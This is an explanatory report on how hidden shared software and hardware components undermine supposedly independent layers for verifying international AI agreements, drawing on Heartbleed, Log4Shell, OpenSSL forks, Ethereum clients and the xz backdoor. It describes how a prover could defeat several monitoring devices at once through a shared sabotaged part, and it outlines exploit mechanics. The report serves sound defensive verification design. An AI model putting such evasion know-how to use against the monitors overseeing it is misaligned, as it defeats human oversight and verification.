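# Hidden shared dependencies in diverse AI verification software and hardware

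## Why layered AI verification depends on independent parts

Verification is how the parties to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping to its rules. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) might cap the computing power used to train a model, require safety tests before wide release, or halt some kinds of development. Researchers have proposed checking such rules in several ways at once, using security features inside AI chips, monitoring equipment in data centres, whistleblowers, interviews and espionage. If the checks fail for unrelated reasons, a violator has to defeat each one separately. But products from different companies and countries often rely on the same software library, chip design or build tool. A flaw or backdoor (a deliberately hidden way in) in that shared part can disable several checks together.

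### Provers, verifiers and the reasons for several checks

The field borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier checks it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a government body or a third party. Rival states often hold both roles. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements require each state to demonstrate its own compliance while it examines everyone else's.

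Baker and colleagues propose a scheme in which the prover first declares which large computing clusters it owns and what it has run on them, using technology meant to keep its models and data secret. The verifier must then establish four things: that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A prover who wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, and will presumably pick the weakest. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, instead divide the problem by control over computing capacity: stopping parties from acquiring it uncontrolled, finding what lies outside the control regime, and preventing escape from the regime. They too look for the place where enforcement would fail first.

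Rivals have reason to want verification because both would gain from cooperating, but neither dares to without assurance about the other. Harack and colleagues compare this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral deal, and they assume that anyone trying to subvert the checks has the resources of a state. No single tool is good enough against such an opponent, so Harack and colleagues recommend combinations in which one tool covers another's weaknesses.

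Nuclear inspection already uses layered verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rely on: nuclear material accounts, site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, such as seals and cameras, where nuclear material is difficult to verify. Under the same glossary, the agency cannot authenticate a device's data or use it to draw independent conclusions if someone has compromised a component critical to the device's security. If a camera and a seal shared such a component, compromising it would disqualify both under this rule.

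Using separate verifying organisations does not remove this problem. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort. Separate staff and budgets protect against one government pressuring the other's inspectors, but both sets of inspectors could still buy equipment that runs the same code.

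### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into verification layers. A layer is a set of similar mechanisms that could by itself check compliance with an agreement, which in their scheme means covering all four of the points above. They describe six:

- on-chip security features, through which the prover's own AI chips record and sign what they have computed
- network taps, separate devices that read the data passing between chips or servers
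- analog sensors, which measure things like power draw so that the verifier can compare them with the declared work
- whistleblower programmes for employees
- interviews of personnel
- national intelligence activities

They call these approaches "largely independent" and acknowledge that many of the technologies have "yet to be built or stress-tested". The three human layers could start with relatively little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. The technical layers could probably be circumvented until a good deal of research is done.

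That was in 2025, and later work has not changed the picture much. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify in detail a network tap for the edge of a data centre, but it remains a design. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms for a related purpose and warns that some are not ready to implement. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, still described the mechanisms it discusses as varying in maturity. Because much of this technology is still being developed, designers can still choose most of the components, which is an advantage for anyone worried about shared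 parts.

Baker and colleagues sorted mechanisms into "largely independent" layers by their assumptions and tradeoffs, and tried to keep any mechanism from appearing in two layers. But two layers with no mechanism in common can still contain the same part. Some of the measures Baker and colleagues suggest for building trust would encourage this sharing. They propose that all parties use the same simple, inspectable designs for monitoring devices, and they observe that many mechanisms face common security problems which may have common solutions. A design that everyone has examined is likely to have fewer flaws, but any remaining flaw will be in every device built to it. A later section discusses which components the technical layers would probably share.

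The human layers, such as the whistleblower programme and interviews, differ from the technical ones because they don't rely on software. They also support the technical layers, since a state that wanted to sabotage its chips would need people to find the weakness or swap the design, and any of those people might talk. Dependence between layers is helpful in this case, but it can also be harmful. A violation run by a few carefully vetted loyalists would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

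### The vocabulary of shared parts

A dependency is anything a product needs in order to work or be built, such as a chip design, a standard, a library (ready-made code for a common task), or a compiler (the program that turns human-written code into machine instructions). For example, a weather app might depend on a mapping library to draw its maps, and that library might use a compression library to unpack the map images. The compression library is then a transitive dependency of the app, meaning a dependency of a dependency, and the app's maker may never have chosen or noticed it.

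Code also spreads through standards. A reference implementation is working code that accompanies a standard and shows how to implement it. The PNG image format has a reference implementation called libpng, a library that a great many programs use to open PNG images instead of writing their own code. Engineers call a project "upstream" of the products that take code or designs from it, so libpng is upstream of these programs.

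IP (intellectual property) cores are the chip equivalent of software libraries. They are reusable blocks of chip design that a chip maker licenses, or takes from an open project, and builds into its own chips. For example, competing phone makers sell handsets whose processors contain cores designed by the British company Arm.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. A banking app may require one before it opens an account on a phone, to make sure that nobody has replaced the phone's operating system. The statement is reliable only if the part of the phone that produces it is trustworthy. The chain of checks has to end at a component called the root of trust, whose correct behaviour is assumed in all later security checks on the device. In a phone, this is typically a small piece of code, fixed in the chip at the factory, that runs when the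 phone is switched on and checks the signature on the next program before it starts.

A hidden shared dependency is a part that two or more supposedly independent products have in common without their users knowing. It creates a risk of common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several redundant parts fail. For example, two alarm clocks on the same household circuit will both stay silent after a power cut, even if their designs differ.

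### Different brand, different code, different origin

Different brands do not guarantee different code or a different origin, though people who buy two products for safety usually go by the brand. For example, Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge come from rival companies, but both build on the open-source project Chromium, so a flaw in Chromium can affect users of either.

Different code is a better sign of independence, but it can still mislead. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a data pipeline that computed figures from a satellite catalogue in two ways and published them only if the results agreed. The two computations used different programming languages, data structures and data representations. They agreed on seven counts, but three were wrong, including one overstated more than fourfold. Both computations had imported the same set of constants, which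 was based on a misreading of the catalogue's satellite status codes. The correction also misread two codes, and the new checks meant to prevent a recurrence didn't detect the mistake. Only a line-by-line reading of the catalogue's definitions revealed it.

This is one case of an honest error in a small system, and the paper draws a design rule from it rather than a general law. The rule is to list every definition that the two paths share and check each against its source. It also applies well to equipment from rival states, because the code in two devices may look nothing alike while both follow the same faulty table, standard or worked example.

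In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system compares their outputs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that independently developed versions failed in correlated ways. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports their conclusion that the independence assumption behind the method does not hold. Separate authorship removes copied code, but the teams still share a specification and probably also struggle with the same hard cases.

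Shared parts are more dangerous when someone may have sabotaged them deliberately. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could run the same computation on devices from different suppliers and compare the answers, which would expose a backdoor in one of them. They limit the claim to backdoors that activate without coordination. If both suppliers have licensed the same sabotaged IP core, the two devices can return the same false answer, and the comparison will not reveal it. The verifier also cannot count on finding the sabotage by inspecting a chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and others that covers attacks including malicious third-party design blocks and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary.

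### Two devices with one part in common

A short calculation shows how much a shared part can cost. Take two monitoring devices, and let *a* be the probability that the first misses a given violation while their shared part is sound, and *b* the same probability for the second. Let *s* be the probability that the shared part fails, in which case both devices miss the violation. There are two ways for the violation to escape. Either the shared part fails, with probability *s*, or it holds, with probability 1 − *s*, and both devices then miss the violation for reasons of their own, with probability *ab*. The joint miss probability is therefore

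*s* + (1 − *s*)*ab*

Let each device miss one violation in a hundred, so that *a* = *b* = 0.01, and let the shared part fail one time in a thousand. Without the shared part the pair would miss one violation in ten thousand. With it the figure is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times as high. The usual remedies then do very little:

| Arrangement | Probability that every device misses |
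|---|---|
| Two devices, no shared part | 0.0001 |
| Two devices, shared part with *s* = 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| The same, with *a* and *b* ten times lower | 0.0010 |
| Three devices at 0.01 each, same shared part | 0.0010 |
| Three devices at 0.01 each, no shared part | 0.000001 |

Adding a third, independent device cuts the joint miss probability by a factor of a hundred. If the third device contains the shared part, it cuts that probability by only about nine per cent. When every device contains the shared part, the joint miss probability cannot fall below *s*, the probability that this part makes them all miss, however good or numerous the devices are.

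Testing the devices one at a time would not reveal this. Each would show a miss rate of about 0.011, and a tester who multiplied the two rates would predict a joint miss rate of 0.00012, roughly a ninth of the true one. Reliability engineers account for this gap with the beta factor, which *Who Audits Whom* defines as the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Here the beta factor is only about nine per cent, but common-cause failures account for nine-tenths of the joint misses.

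The formula assumes that when the shared part fails, neither device can detect violations and no alarm sounds. If the failure disabled only one device or set off an alarm, the shared part would add less risk. The formula also assumes that while the shared part works, the two devices miss violations independently of each other. Knight and Leveson's result gives reason to doubt this, and if the devices tend to miss the same violations, the true figure is higher still. Finally, the formula treats *s* as a fixed rate, like the failure rate of a light bulb.

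That last assumption is the hardest to justify when facing an adversary. A verifier can make *a* behave like a true frequency by choosing what to check at random. In the scheme of Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier challenges randomly chosen records of a data centre's traffic, and 3,200 challenges give a 96 per cent chance of catching a prover who has misreported 0.1 per cent of them. More challenges would raise that chance, because the prover cannot predict which records will be chosen. But a state that has found or planted a flaw in the shared part can leave it alone through years of faultless operation and trigger it on the day of the violation, when the chance of failure is close to one.

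A clean record is therefore weak evidence that *s* is low. *s* has to be the verifier's degree of belief that the rival holds such a flaw and is saving it, and one competent analyst could easily put it at one in a thousand while another puts it at one in ten. At one in ten, adding the second device lowers the chance of a miss only from 0.109 to 0.100.

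## Shared software libraries: Heartbleed and Log4Shell

The software that two devices share is often a library. Few programmers write their own code for encryption or logging, because free libraries already do these jobs and home-made encryption tends to contain errors. Two such libraries turned out to have serious flaws, OpenSSL (encryption) in 2014 and Log4j (logging) in 2021, and researchers measured how widespread each flaw was.

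### How one library enters many products

In the simplest case, a developer chooses the library directly. To add encrypted connections, for example, the developer links the program to OpenSSL so that it can call OpenSSL's functions. With dynamic linking, the library stays in a separate file that the program loads when it runs. Anyone with administrator access to the computer can find that file and check its version, and one update repairs every program that loads it. With static linking, the build process copies the library's machine code into the program itself, so a buyer would have to search the program for traces of the library.

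A tool called a package manager downloads transitive dependencies automatically and can list them all for the developer. The buyer usually receives only the finished program, and doesn't see these dependencies unless the vendor supplies a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components. Aumasson, Kolegov and Stathopoulou (2021), in *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients*, warn that the deeper a dependency is, the less likely developers and auditors are to notice it, which makes it a better target for a backdoor.

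Some developers copy a library's source code into their own project, for example to stop outside changes from breaking it. The package manager then no longer lists the library, and Aumasson and colleagues note that finding it takes special software, which a later section covers. The copy also gets no fixes unless someone copies them over.

Routers, firewalls and cameras run firmware, software that the vendor builds into the device and usually delivers as a single file, or image. An image can contain a complete operating system with many libraries. The buyer sees one version number for the whole image, and perhaps a list of open-source licences in the manual. In most cases only the vendor can replace one of these libraries.

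Finally, developers can fork a project by copying its code and continuing it under a new name. The old code stays in the fork until someone rewrites or deletes it. A buyer may know the fork's name but find nothing when searching for the original's. These routes can also combine, as when a firewall's firmware includes a program that bundles a copy of a fork.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites and mail servers. In March 2012, its developers released a version with an optional feature called Heartbeat, which lets one side of a connection check that the other is still there. One side sends some data and states its length, and the other sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the amount of data that had arrived. An attacker could send one byte, state a length of 64,000, and get back that byte followed by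 almost 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the computer's memory. This could include passwords or the server's private key, which the server uses to prove its identity. The fixed version discards any request whose stated length exceeds the data received.

The flaw, known as Heartbleed, became public on 7 April 2014, after a Google employee and the security firm Codenomicon had each found it. It seems to have been an honest mistake, unlike the xz backdoor described in the next section. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues began measuring its spread two days after the disclosure, as they report in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014). They scanned the million most popular websites and random samples of all public internet addresses, sending each server an empty Heartbeat request with a stated length of zero. Correct software ignores such a request, but vulnerable versions of OpenSSL replied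 with meaningless padding, so the test revealed the flaw without reading the server's memory.

By then many sites had already installed the fix, so the researchers had to estimate how many had been vulnerable at the start. For the upper bound, 60 per cent of popular sites with encryption supported Heartbeat, and 91 per cent of these ran web server software known to be vulnerable, which gives about 55 per cent. The lower bound came from older survey data. In that survey, 32.6 per cent of sites supported newer versions of TLS that OpenSSL had introduced together with Heartbeat, and 72.7 per cent of those ran the vulnerable server software, which gives about 24 per cent. One library flaw therefore exposed about 24 to 55 per cent of popular encrypted websites, including at least 44 of the top 100.

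The 500 most popular sites had all installed the fix within 48 hours. At that point, 11 per cent of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable, along with an estimated two million web servers across the internet. Patching stalled after about two weeks, and 3 per cent of those encrypted sites remained vulnerable in early June. Devices with built-in software did worse, making up 56 per cent of the vulnerable machines in a late April scan. Durumeric and colleagues thought that many of the devices' administrators probably had no way to fix them.

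These figures are slightly too low because a bug made the scanner record a machine as safe whenever a test timed out. This produced a false negative rate of 6.5 to 10.5 per cent. A monitoring device with the same bug would report compliance whenever a check timed out.

#### Stolen keys outlast the fix

If an attacker had already copied a site's private key, the site needed not only the fix but also a new key and a new certificate, the signed document that ties a key to a website. About 73 per cent of the machines vulnerable two days after disclosure had the fix a month later, but only 10 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites had replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14 per cent kept the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection.

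*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found a somewhat better response. Three weeks after disclosure, over 73 per cent of vulnerable certificates had not been reissued and over 87 per cent had not been revoked. The results probably differ because Durumeric and colleagues started with sites that had been slow to install the fix.

The same problem would affect verification equipment. If a monitoring device signs its measurements with a key that may have leaked, the verifier needs to replace the key as well as the software. Otherwise, the prover could use the old key to forge measurements.

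Nobody knows for certain whether attackers used Heartbleed before its disclosure in April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attempts before then, but the recordings covered only part of the two years the flaw had existed. They detected the first attack less than a day after the disclosure.

#### The same flaw in rival vendors' equipment

Security equipment was vulnerable too. Durumeric and colleagues examined the certificates of vulnerable machines and identified 74 kinds of affected devices and software packages. These included firewalls and virtual private network (VPN) devices from the American companies Cisco, Fortinet, SonicWALL, WatchGuard and Barracuda, and from the Chinese company TOPSEC. They also included security cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision, storage devices from the Taiwanese companies Synology and QNAP, and a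 management tool used by Russian internet providers. A buyer who placed a Chinese firewall behind an American one for extra safety could have had the same vulnerability in both.

Each vendor on this list had at least some vulnerable devices, but the number of products varied a lot. Cisco's list of possibly vulnerable products had grown to more than 80 by 14 April, according to eWeek's *Cisco, Juniper Work to Protect Networking Gear vs. Heartbleed*. Neither Cisco nor Juniper knew about the flaw before the public announcement. Network Computing's *Networking Vendors Issue Heartbleed Fixes* also names F5 and Aruba as affected, and quotes a networking expert who wondered how many other vendors used OpenSSL without disclosing it.

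Customers could do little themselves. The vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC advised users who could not update OpenSSL to rebuild it with Heartbeat switched off. But this requires the source code and the ability to install the rebuilt version, which the owner of a sealed firewall normally lacks.

The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL's code and not in the standard, so products that used a different TLS library were safe. Durumeric and colleagues name six such libraries, including GnuTLS and NSS, that either rejected the malformed requests or did not support Heartbeat. Microsoft's web server IIS was not vulnerable, but the scan found 195 popular sites that ran IIS and were still vulnerable. On these sites, a separate product in front of the server handled the encryption and contained the flaw. An audit of the web server alone would have missed it.

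### Forks and bundled copies of OpenSSL

After Heartbleed, developers of the OpenBSD operating system forked OpenSSL to create LibreSSL, and Google published its own fork, BoringSSL. Both teams deleted a lot of old code. However, a flaw from 2022 shows that a buyer who seeks variety by choosing one product with LibreSSL and another with OpenSSL gets encryption code that is only partly different.

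The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2022-0778, is in a routine that computes square roots in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed value like the hours on a clock. The routine needs that value to be a prime number, and with other values it could run forever. According to OpenSSL (2022), an attacker could put such a value in a certificate and make the program reading it hang. The attacker did not need a valid certificate, because software reads a certificate before it checks the signature.

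LibreSSL also released a fix for a bug in which a malicious certificate "can cause an infinite loop", and credited two Google researchers whom OpenSSL had also credited. The release notice, reproduced in june's announcement of *LibreTLS 3.5.1*, is dated 15 March 2022, the same day as OpenSSL's advisory. LibreSSL's notes do not mention the CVE number, so an auditor searching for it there would not have found this entry.

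BoringSSL also contained the faulty routine but was mostly unaffected. The encryption method uses mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and OpenSSL allowed a certificate to define its own curve. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2022) explains that BoringSSL accepts only known curves, so a certificate could not deliver a bad value to the routine. Only programs that passed untrusted numbers directly to certain BoringSSL functions were at risk. Two products can therefore share flawed code that an attacker can reach in only one of them.

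#### How much of the old code remains

Forks can keep such flaws for a long time. On 30 September 2025, OpenSSL (2025) announced a flaw in how it decrypts certain password-protected messages, which could make a program read and write outside the memory it had reserved. LibreSSL had split from OpenSSL eleven years earlier, but *LibreSSL 4.0.1, 4.1.1 released* (busterb, 2025) announced a fix for the same flaw, CVE-2025-9230, on the same day. It attributed the fix to two researchers "via OpenSSL".

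But forks do diverge over time. In January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve flaws, and BoringSSL (2026) published a list explaining why none of them affected its library. Eight had entered OpenSSL after the split, and the other four were in code that BoringSSL's developers had deleted when they made the fork. Some risk remained, because several of the flaws came from careless use of a data structure that BoringSSL still has. Its developers checked every use and found no such mistakes.

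An auditor should therefore check when a fork split from the original project, which old code is still in both, and whether outside data can reach that code, rather than counting the fork as either the same library or a different one. These checks have become more urgent as AI has become good at finding old flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* credits the twelve January findings to the company AISLE, whose system analysed the code autonomously. Some of the flaws dated from 1998, long before any of the forks. AISLE reported what it found, but a state with a similar system could keep its findings secret.

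Bundled copies often fall behind on fixes. EDK II, an open-source project for the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads, contains a copy of OpenSSL. Ubuntu, which distributes EDK II for use in virtual machines, published a notice listing 23 vulnerabilities in that copy, including CVE-2022-0778. OSV's database entry *USN-7894-1* (2025) dates the notice to 26 November 2025, more than three and a half years after OpenSSL fixed that flaw. An administrator who had updated the system's ordinary OpenSSL package in 2022 could reasonably have thought the flaw was fixed. Ubuntu describes the attacks as possible and does not claim that each vulnerability was exploitable in EDK II.

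### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, such as records of failed logins. A feature called lookups replaced certain codes in log messages with other information, such as the computer's name. One kind of lookup used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), which can fetch data and program objects from other computers.

Log4j also carried out lookups in text supplied by outsiders. An attacker could type a JNDI lookup containing their own server's address into the name field of a login form. When the program logged the failed login, Log4j contacted that server. The server could reply with a reference to Java code, which the program would download and run, giving the attacker control of the program.

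The Log4j flaw known as Log4Shell became public in December 2021. It affected all versions from 2.0 to 2.14.1, and the feature that caused it was on by default in many of them.

Few auditors would have started with a logging library, since it has no security function. A few months before Log4Shell was disclosed, Aumasson and colleagues noted that reviewers pay less attention to components that seem uncritical, although every dependency runs with the same privileges as the rest of the program. The parts list for a monitoring device therefore has to include mundane components as well as the encryption and signing code.

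#### Counting the affected packages

Google (2021) searched Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, for packages that depended on Log4j. On 16 December it counted 35,863 with at least one affected version, over 8 per cent of the collection. About 7,000 of these depended on Log4j directly, and the rest, about four in five, got it through another package. In most of the affected packages Log4j was five levels down in the chain of dependencies, and in some it was nine.

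Google later corrected the total. Log4j comes in two packages: log4j-core, which does the logging, and log4j-api, which defines the interface other programs use. The first count included both, but the flaw was only in log4j-core. The corrected figure, from 19 December, was over 17,000 packages, or about 4 per cent of the collection. Google did not recalculate how many of these were direct, so the four-in-five share applies to the original, larger set. The corrected figure is still high, given that the average security notice affects 2 per cent of the collection and the median one less than 0.1 per cent.

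The correction matters to anyone who compares parts lists, because searching for the name "Log4j" flagged about twice as many packages as depended on the flawed part. The total is also a poor measure of how many installed systems were vulnerable, since one package might run on a million computers and another on none. It leaves out programs that vendors ship directly to customers.

Deep dependencies slowed the repair. Java packages commonly specify one exact version of each dependency, so a fix five levels down may require the maintainers of several packages to publish updates one after another. By 19 December, a quarter of the affected packages had fixed versions. Google expected the rest to take years, since maintainers had fixed only 48 per cent of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws.

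#### Finding the copies

Companies and governments first had to find out where they had Log4j. Cybersecurity Dive quoted an assessment that organisations were "still trying to build their inventory before they start to react". The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reviewed the episode in July 2022 and found that there was no comprehensive list of where Log4j was in use. One federal department told the board it had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer.

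Those organisations were searching their own systems and wanted to find every copy. A verifier examining a rival's equipment would have less access, and perhaps less cooperation. Asking the vendors would not be enough, because a vendor could unknowingly include Log4j inside another component and honestly say that it did not use Log4j.

### Overlap between programs meant to be different

Heartbleed and Log4Shell show how widely a single library can spread, but not how much two particular products have in common. Some of the best figures on this come from Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain together without a central operator. The Ethereum community encourages several teams to write separate programs for these computers to run, so that a bug in one program does not bring down the network. If the programs still share a lot of code, a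 lack of interest in diversity is not the reason.

Soto-Valero, Monperrus and Baudry (2022), in *The Multibillion Dollar Software Supply Chain of Ethereum*, compared two of them, Besu and Teku. Both are written in Java, by different teams. The researchers used the projects' own build tool to list everything that each program depended on in January 2022, and then counted the third-party components and suppliers in common:

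| | Besu | Teku | In both | Share of Besu's | Share of Teku's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party dependencies | 355 | 293 | 190 | 53.5% | 64.8% |
| Suppliers | 165 | 146 | 92 | 55.8% | 63.0% |

The Jaccard similarity, another measure of the overlap, is the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across the two programs combined. Here it is 190/458, or 0.41.

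However, the two programs do different jobs: Besu processes transactions, while Teku handles how the computers agree on the state of the record. Neither can replace the other, so the figures show how much two teams rely on the same suppliers, not that a backup would fail along with the program it backs up. The common language probably explains some of the overlap, since Java developers choose from the same collection of packages.

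One of the 190 shared components was Log4j. Teku's developers rushed out an update in December 2021, and Soto-Valero and colleagues knew of no successful attack on either program. They estimated that moving Besu to a different logging library would mean changing fewer than ten files, so this overlap would have been easy to avoid. The dependency and supplier lists also changed quickly. Over one year, Besu gained 127 dependencies and 49 suppliers, and Teku gained 79 and 22. A comparison made when a verifier approves a device would soon be out of date if the device kept receiving updates.

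#### Programs that can replace each other

The review by Aumasson and colleagues is closer to the situation of redundant verification devices. It covers four programs, including Teku, that do the same job in four programming languages:

| Program | Language | Direct dependencies | All dependencies | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | Rust | 121 | 440 | 15 |
| Nimbus | Nim | 43 | 56 | 3 |
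| Prysm | Go | 93 | 665 | 13 |
| Teku | Java | 48 | 230 | 13 |

All four programs used the same library, blst, to create and check digital signatures, even though packages for different languages come from different collections. (Nimbus switched to another library on less common processors.) Each program called blst through an adapter for its own language. If blst had accepted forged signatures, all four programs could have accepted them too. The reviewers had no evidence of such a flaw, and blst had received intense scrutiny, but using four languages gave no protection against a flaw in the shared library.

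The reviewers also found a weakness in Lighthouse, Nimbus and Prysm that did not come from a shared library. The three teams had written their own code for the same control interface, and outsiders could overload the programs with resource-intensive requests if that interface was open to the internet. The reviewers reported this to the developers.

The table lists 230 dependencies for Teku, while the comparison with Besu lists 293. The comparison was made five months later, and Aumasson and colleagues had left out some categories, such as direct dependencies that Teku needs only for testing. Parties comparing two devices therefore need to agree first on how to count dependencies.

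Diversity can still help a great deal against other kinds of failure. In *Highly Available Blockchain Nodes With N-Version Design*, Ron, Soto-Valero and colleagues (2023) placed four interchangeable Ethereum programs, including Besu, behind a common interface that tried another program if the first gave a bad answer. They then made the operating system return errors to each program at random. The best single program gave a timely, correct and up-to-date answer 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 98.5 per cent for the combination. The programs coped differently with the same errors, so one could often answer when another failed. But the experiment simulated a faulty environment, not an attacker who knew of a flaw in a library that all four contained.

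#### Shared flaws in operating systems

Two products can share many components but few flaws, or the reverse, so it also makes sense to count shared flaws directly. García, Bessani and colleagues did this for eleven operating systems in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), using roughly 15 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. For each of the 55 possible pairs, they counted the vulnerabilities that affected both systems. After they excluded flaws in applications and flaws that an attacker could use only with local access to the machine, more than half of the pairs had at most one shared vulnerability.

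This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build redundant devices on different operating systems. However, the count includes only overlaps that someone noticed and reported, and LibreSSL's notes from 2022 show how a shared flaw can be listed without its catalogue number. The overlap also depended on whether the systems had a common origin. Different versions of Windows shared many vulnerabilities, while Windows and OpenBSD shared very few.

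## Shared build and release channels: the xz backdoor

Two devices can have no libraries in common and still depend on the same people and tools. The same volunteer may maintain code in both, and their vendors may use the same compiler or download components from the same website. Few of these dependencies appear in a list of libraries, yet anyone who controls one may be able to put a backdoor into every product that relies on it. In 2024 somebody nearly put a backdoor into Linux servers around the world through a compression library.

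### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools that includes a library called liblzma. Lasse Collin designed the file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, and continued to run the project as an unpaid hobby. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use XZ Utils.

In October 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reports that between April and June 2022, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand the project to someone else. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited the time he could give it, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The email addresses behind many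 of these messages appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to push Collin into sharing control.

By the end of December 2022, fourteen months after first contributing, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly. Jia Tan first published a release in March 2023. The new position also gave Jia Tan influence outside the project. Google's free testing service, OSS-Fuzz, began sending its XZ Utils bug reports to Jia Tan, and in March 2024 Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel.

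Jia Tan had also contributed to libarchive, a separate library for handling archive files. A November 2021 change to it replaced a safe function with a less safe one. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, could not tell whether the change was related to the later attack. An auditor comparing a product that used libarchive with one that used liblzma would have found no library in common, although the same person had written code for both libraries.

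Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Lins and colleagues suspect a sophisticated organisation with stable funding, because the operation was long and complex. A verifier should expect a rival state to be at least as patient.

### A release archive that differed from the repository

Open-source projects usually keep their code in a public repository, which records every change. For each release, many maintainers also prepare an archive on their own computers and upload it. The archive often includes files that aren't in the repository, such as ready-made build instructions, so that people need fewer tools to build the program. Reviewers therefore expect the archive to differ somewhat from the repository and rarely check the differences.

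On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils. Its archive contained an altered build file that was not in the repository, and when certain Linux distributions built liblzma from this archive, the library contained a backdoor. Version 5.6.1, published on 9 March, also had a backdoor. Collin (Larhzu) confirmed in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan had created and signed both archives. A distributor who checked the signatures would have found them valid, because a signature proves only who made a file, not that the person was honest.

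Distributions such as Debian and Fedora collect thousands of programs, build them and deliver them to users. The backdoor could not spread until they adopted the new version. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer and filed a request with Ubuntu, while an otherwise unknown account called Hans Jansen asked Debian to update.

### How a compression library reached OpenSSH

The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions modified it to notify systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on many Linux machines. The modified OpenSSH loaded a library called libsystemd, which loaded liblzma. The backdoor in liblzma therefore ran inside OpenSSH, where it let an attacker with a particular secret key run commands on the server without logging in.

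OpenSSH's source code did not refer to the xz library that carried the backdoor. Only the copies that some distributors had built loaded that library, so an auditor could have read all of the source code, or compared OpenSSH's dependencies with those of another login program, without finding the connection. To find such connections in verification equipment, an auditor has to list what the device's own copy of a program loads when it runs.

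An unrelated change could also have removed the connection. On 29 February 2024, five days after the first bad release, a developer proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox thinks it would have defeated the attack, but distributors had not yet shipped it.

### Which distributions received the backdoor

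Cox gives the dates for Debian and explains why Arch, Gentoo and NixOS had no path from OpenSSH to liblzma. Meissner (2024) gives the dates for openSUSE in *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library*. Red Hat (2024) describes its own products and Fedora, and AhnLab's *XZ Utils Library Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-3094)* covers Kali.

| Distribution | Received a bad version? | What happened |
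|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable and testing | Yes, from 26 February and 5 March | The backdoor worked; Debian went back to an older version on 28 March |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | Yes, 7 to 28 March | openSUSE advised Tumbleweed users with internet-facing OpenSSH to reinstall |
| Kali | Yes, 26 to 29 March | AhnLab advised users to downgrade |
| Fedora Rawhide | Yes | Red Hat told users to stop using it immediately |
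| Fedora 40 beta | Yes | The backdoor apparently did not take effect |
| Ubuntu (development version) | Yes | Ubuntu delayed its beta by a week and rebuilt every package |
| Arch, Gentoo, NixOS | Yes | OpenSSH did not load libsystemd |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | No | |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise, openSUSE Leap | No | SUSE builds them separately from Tumbleweed |

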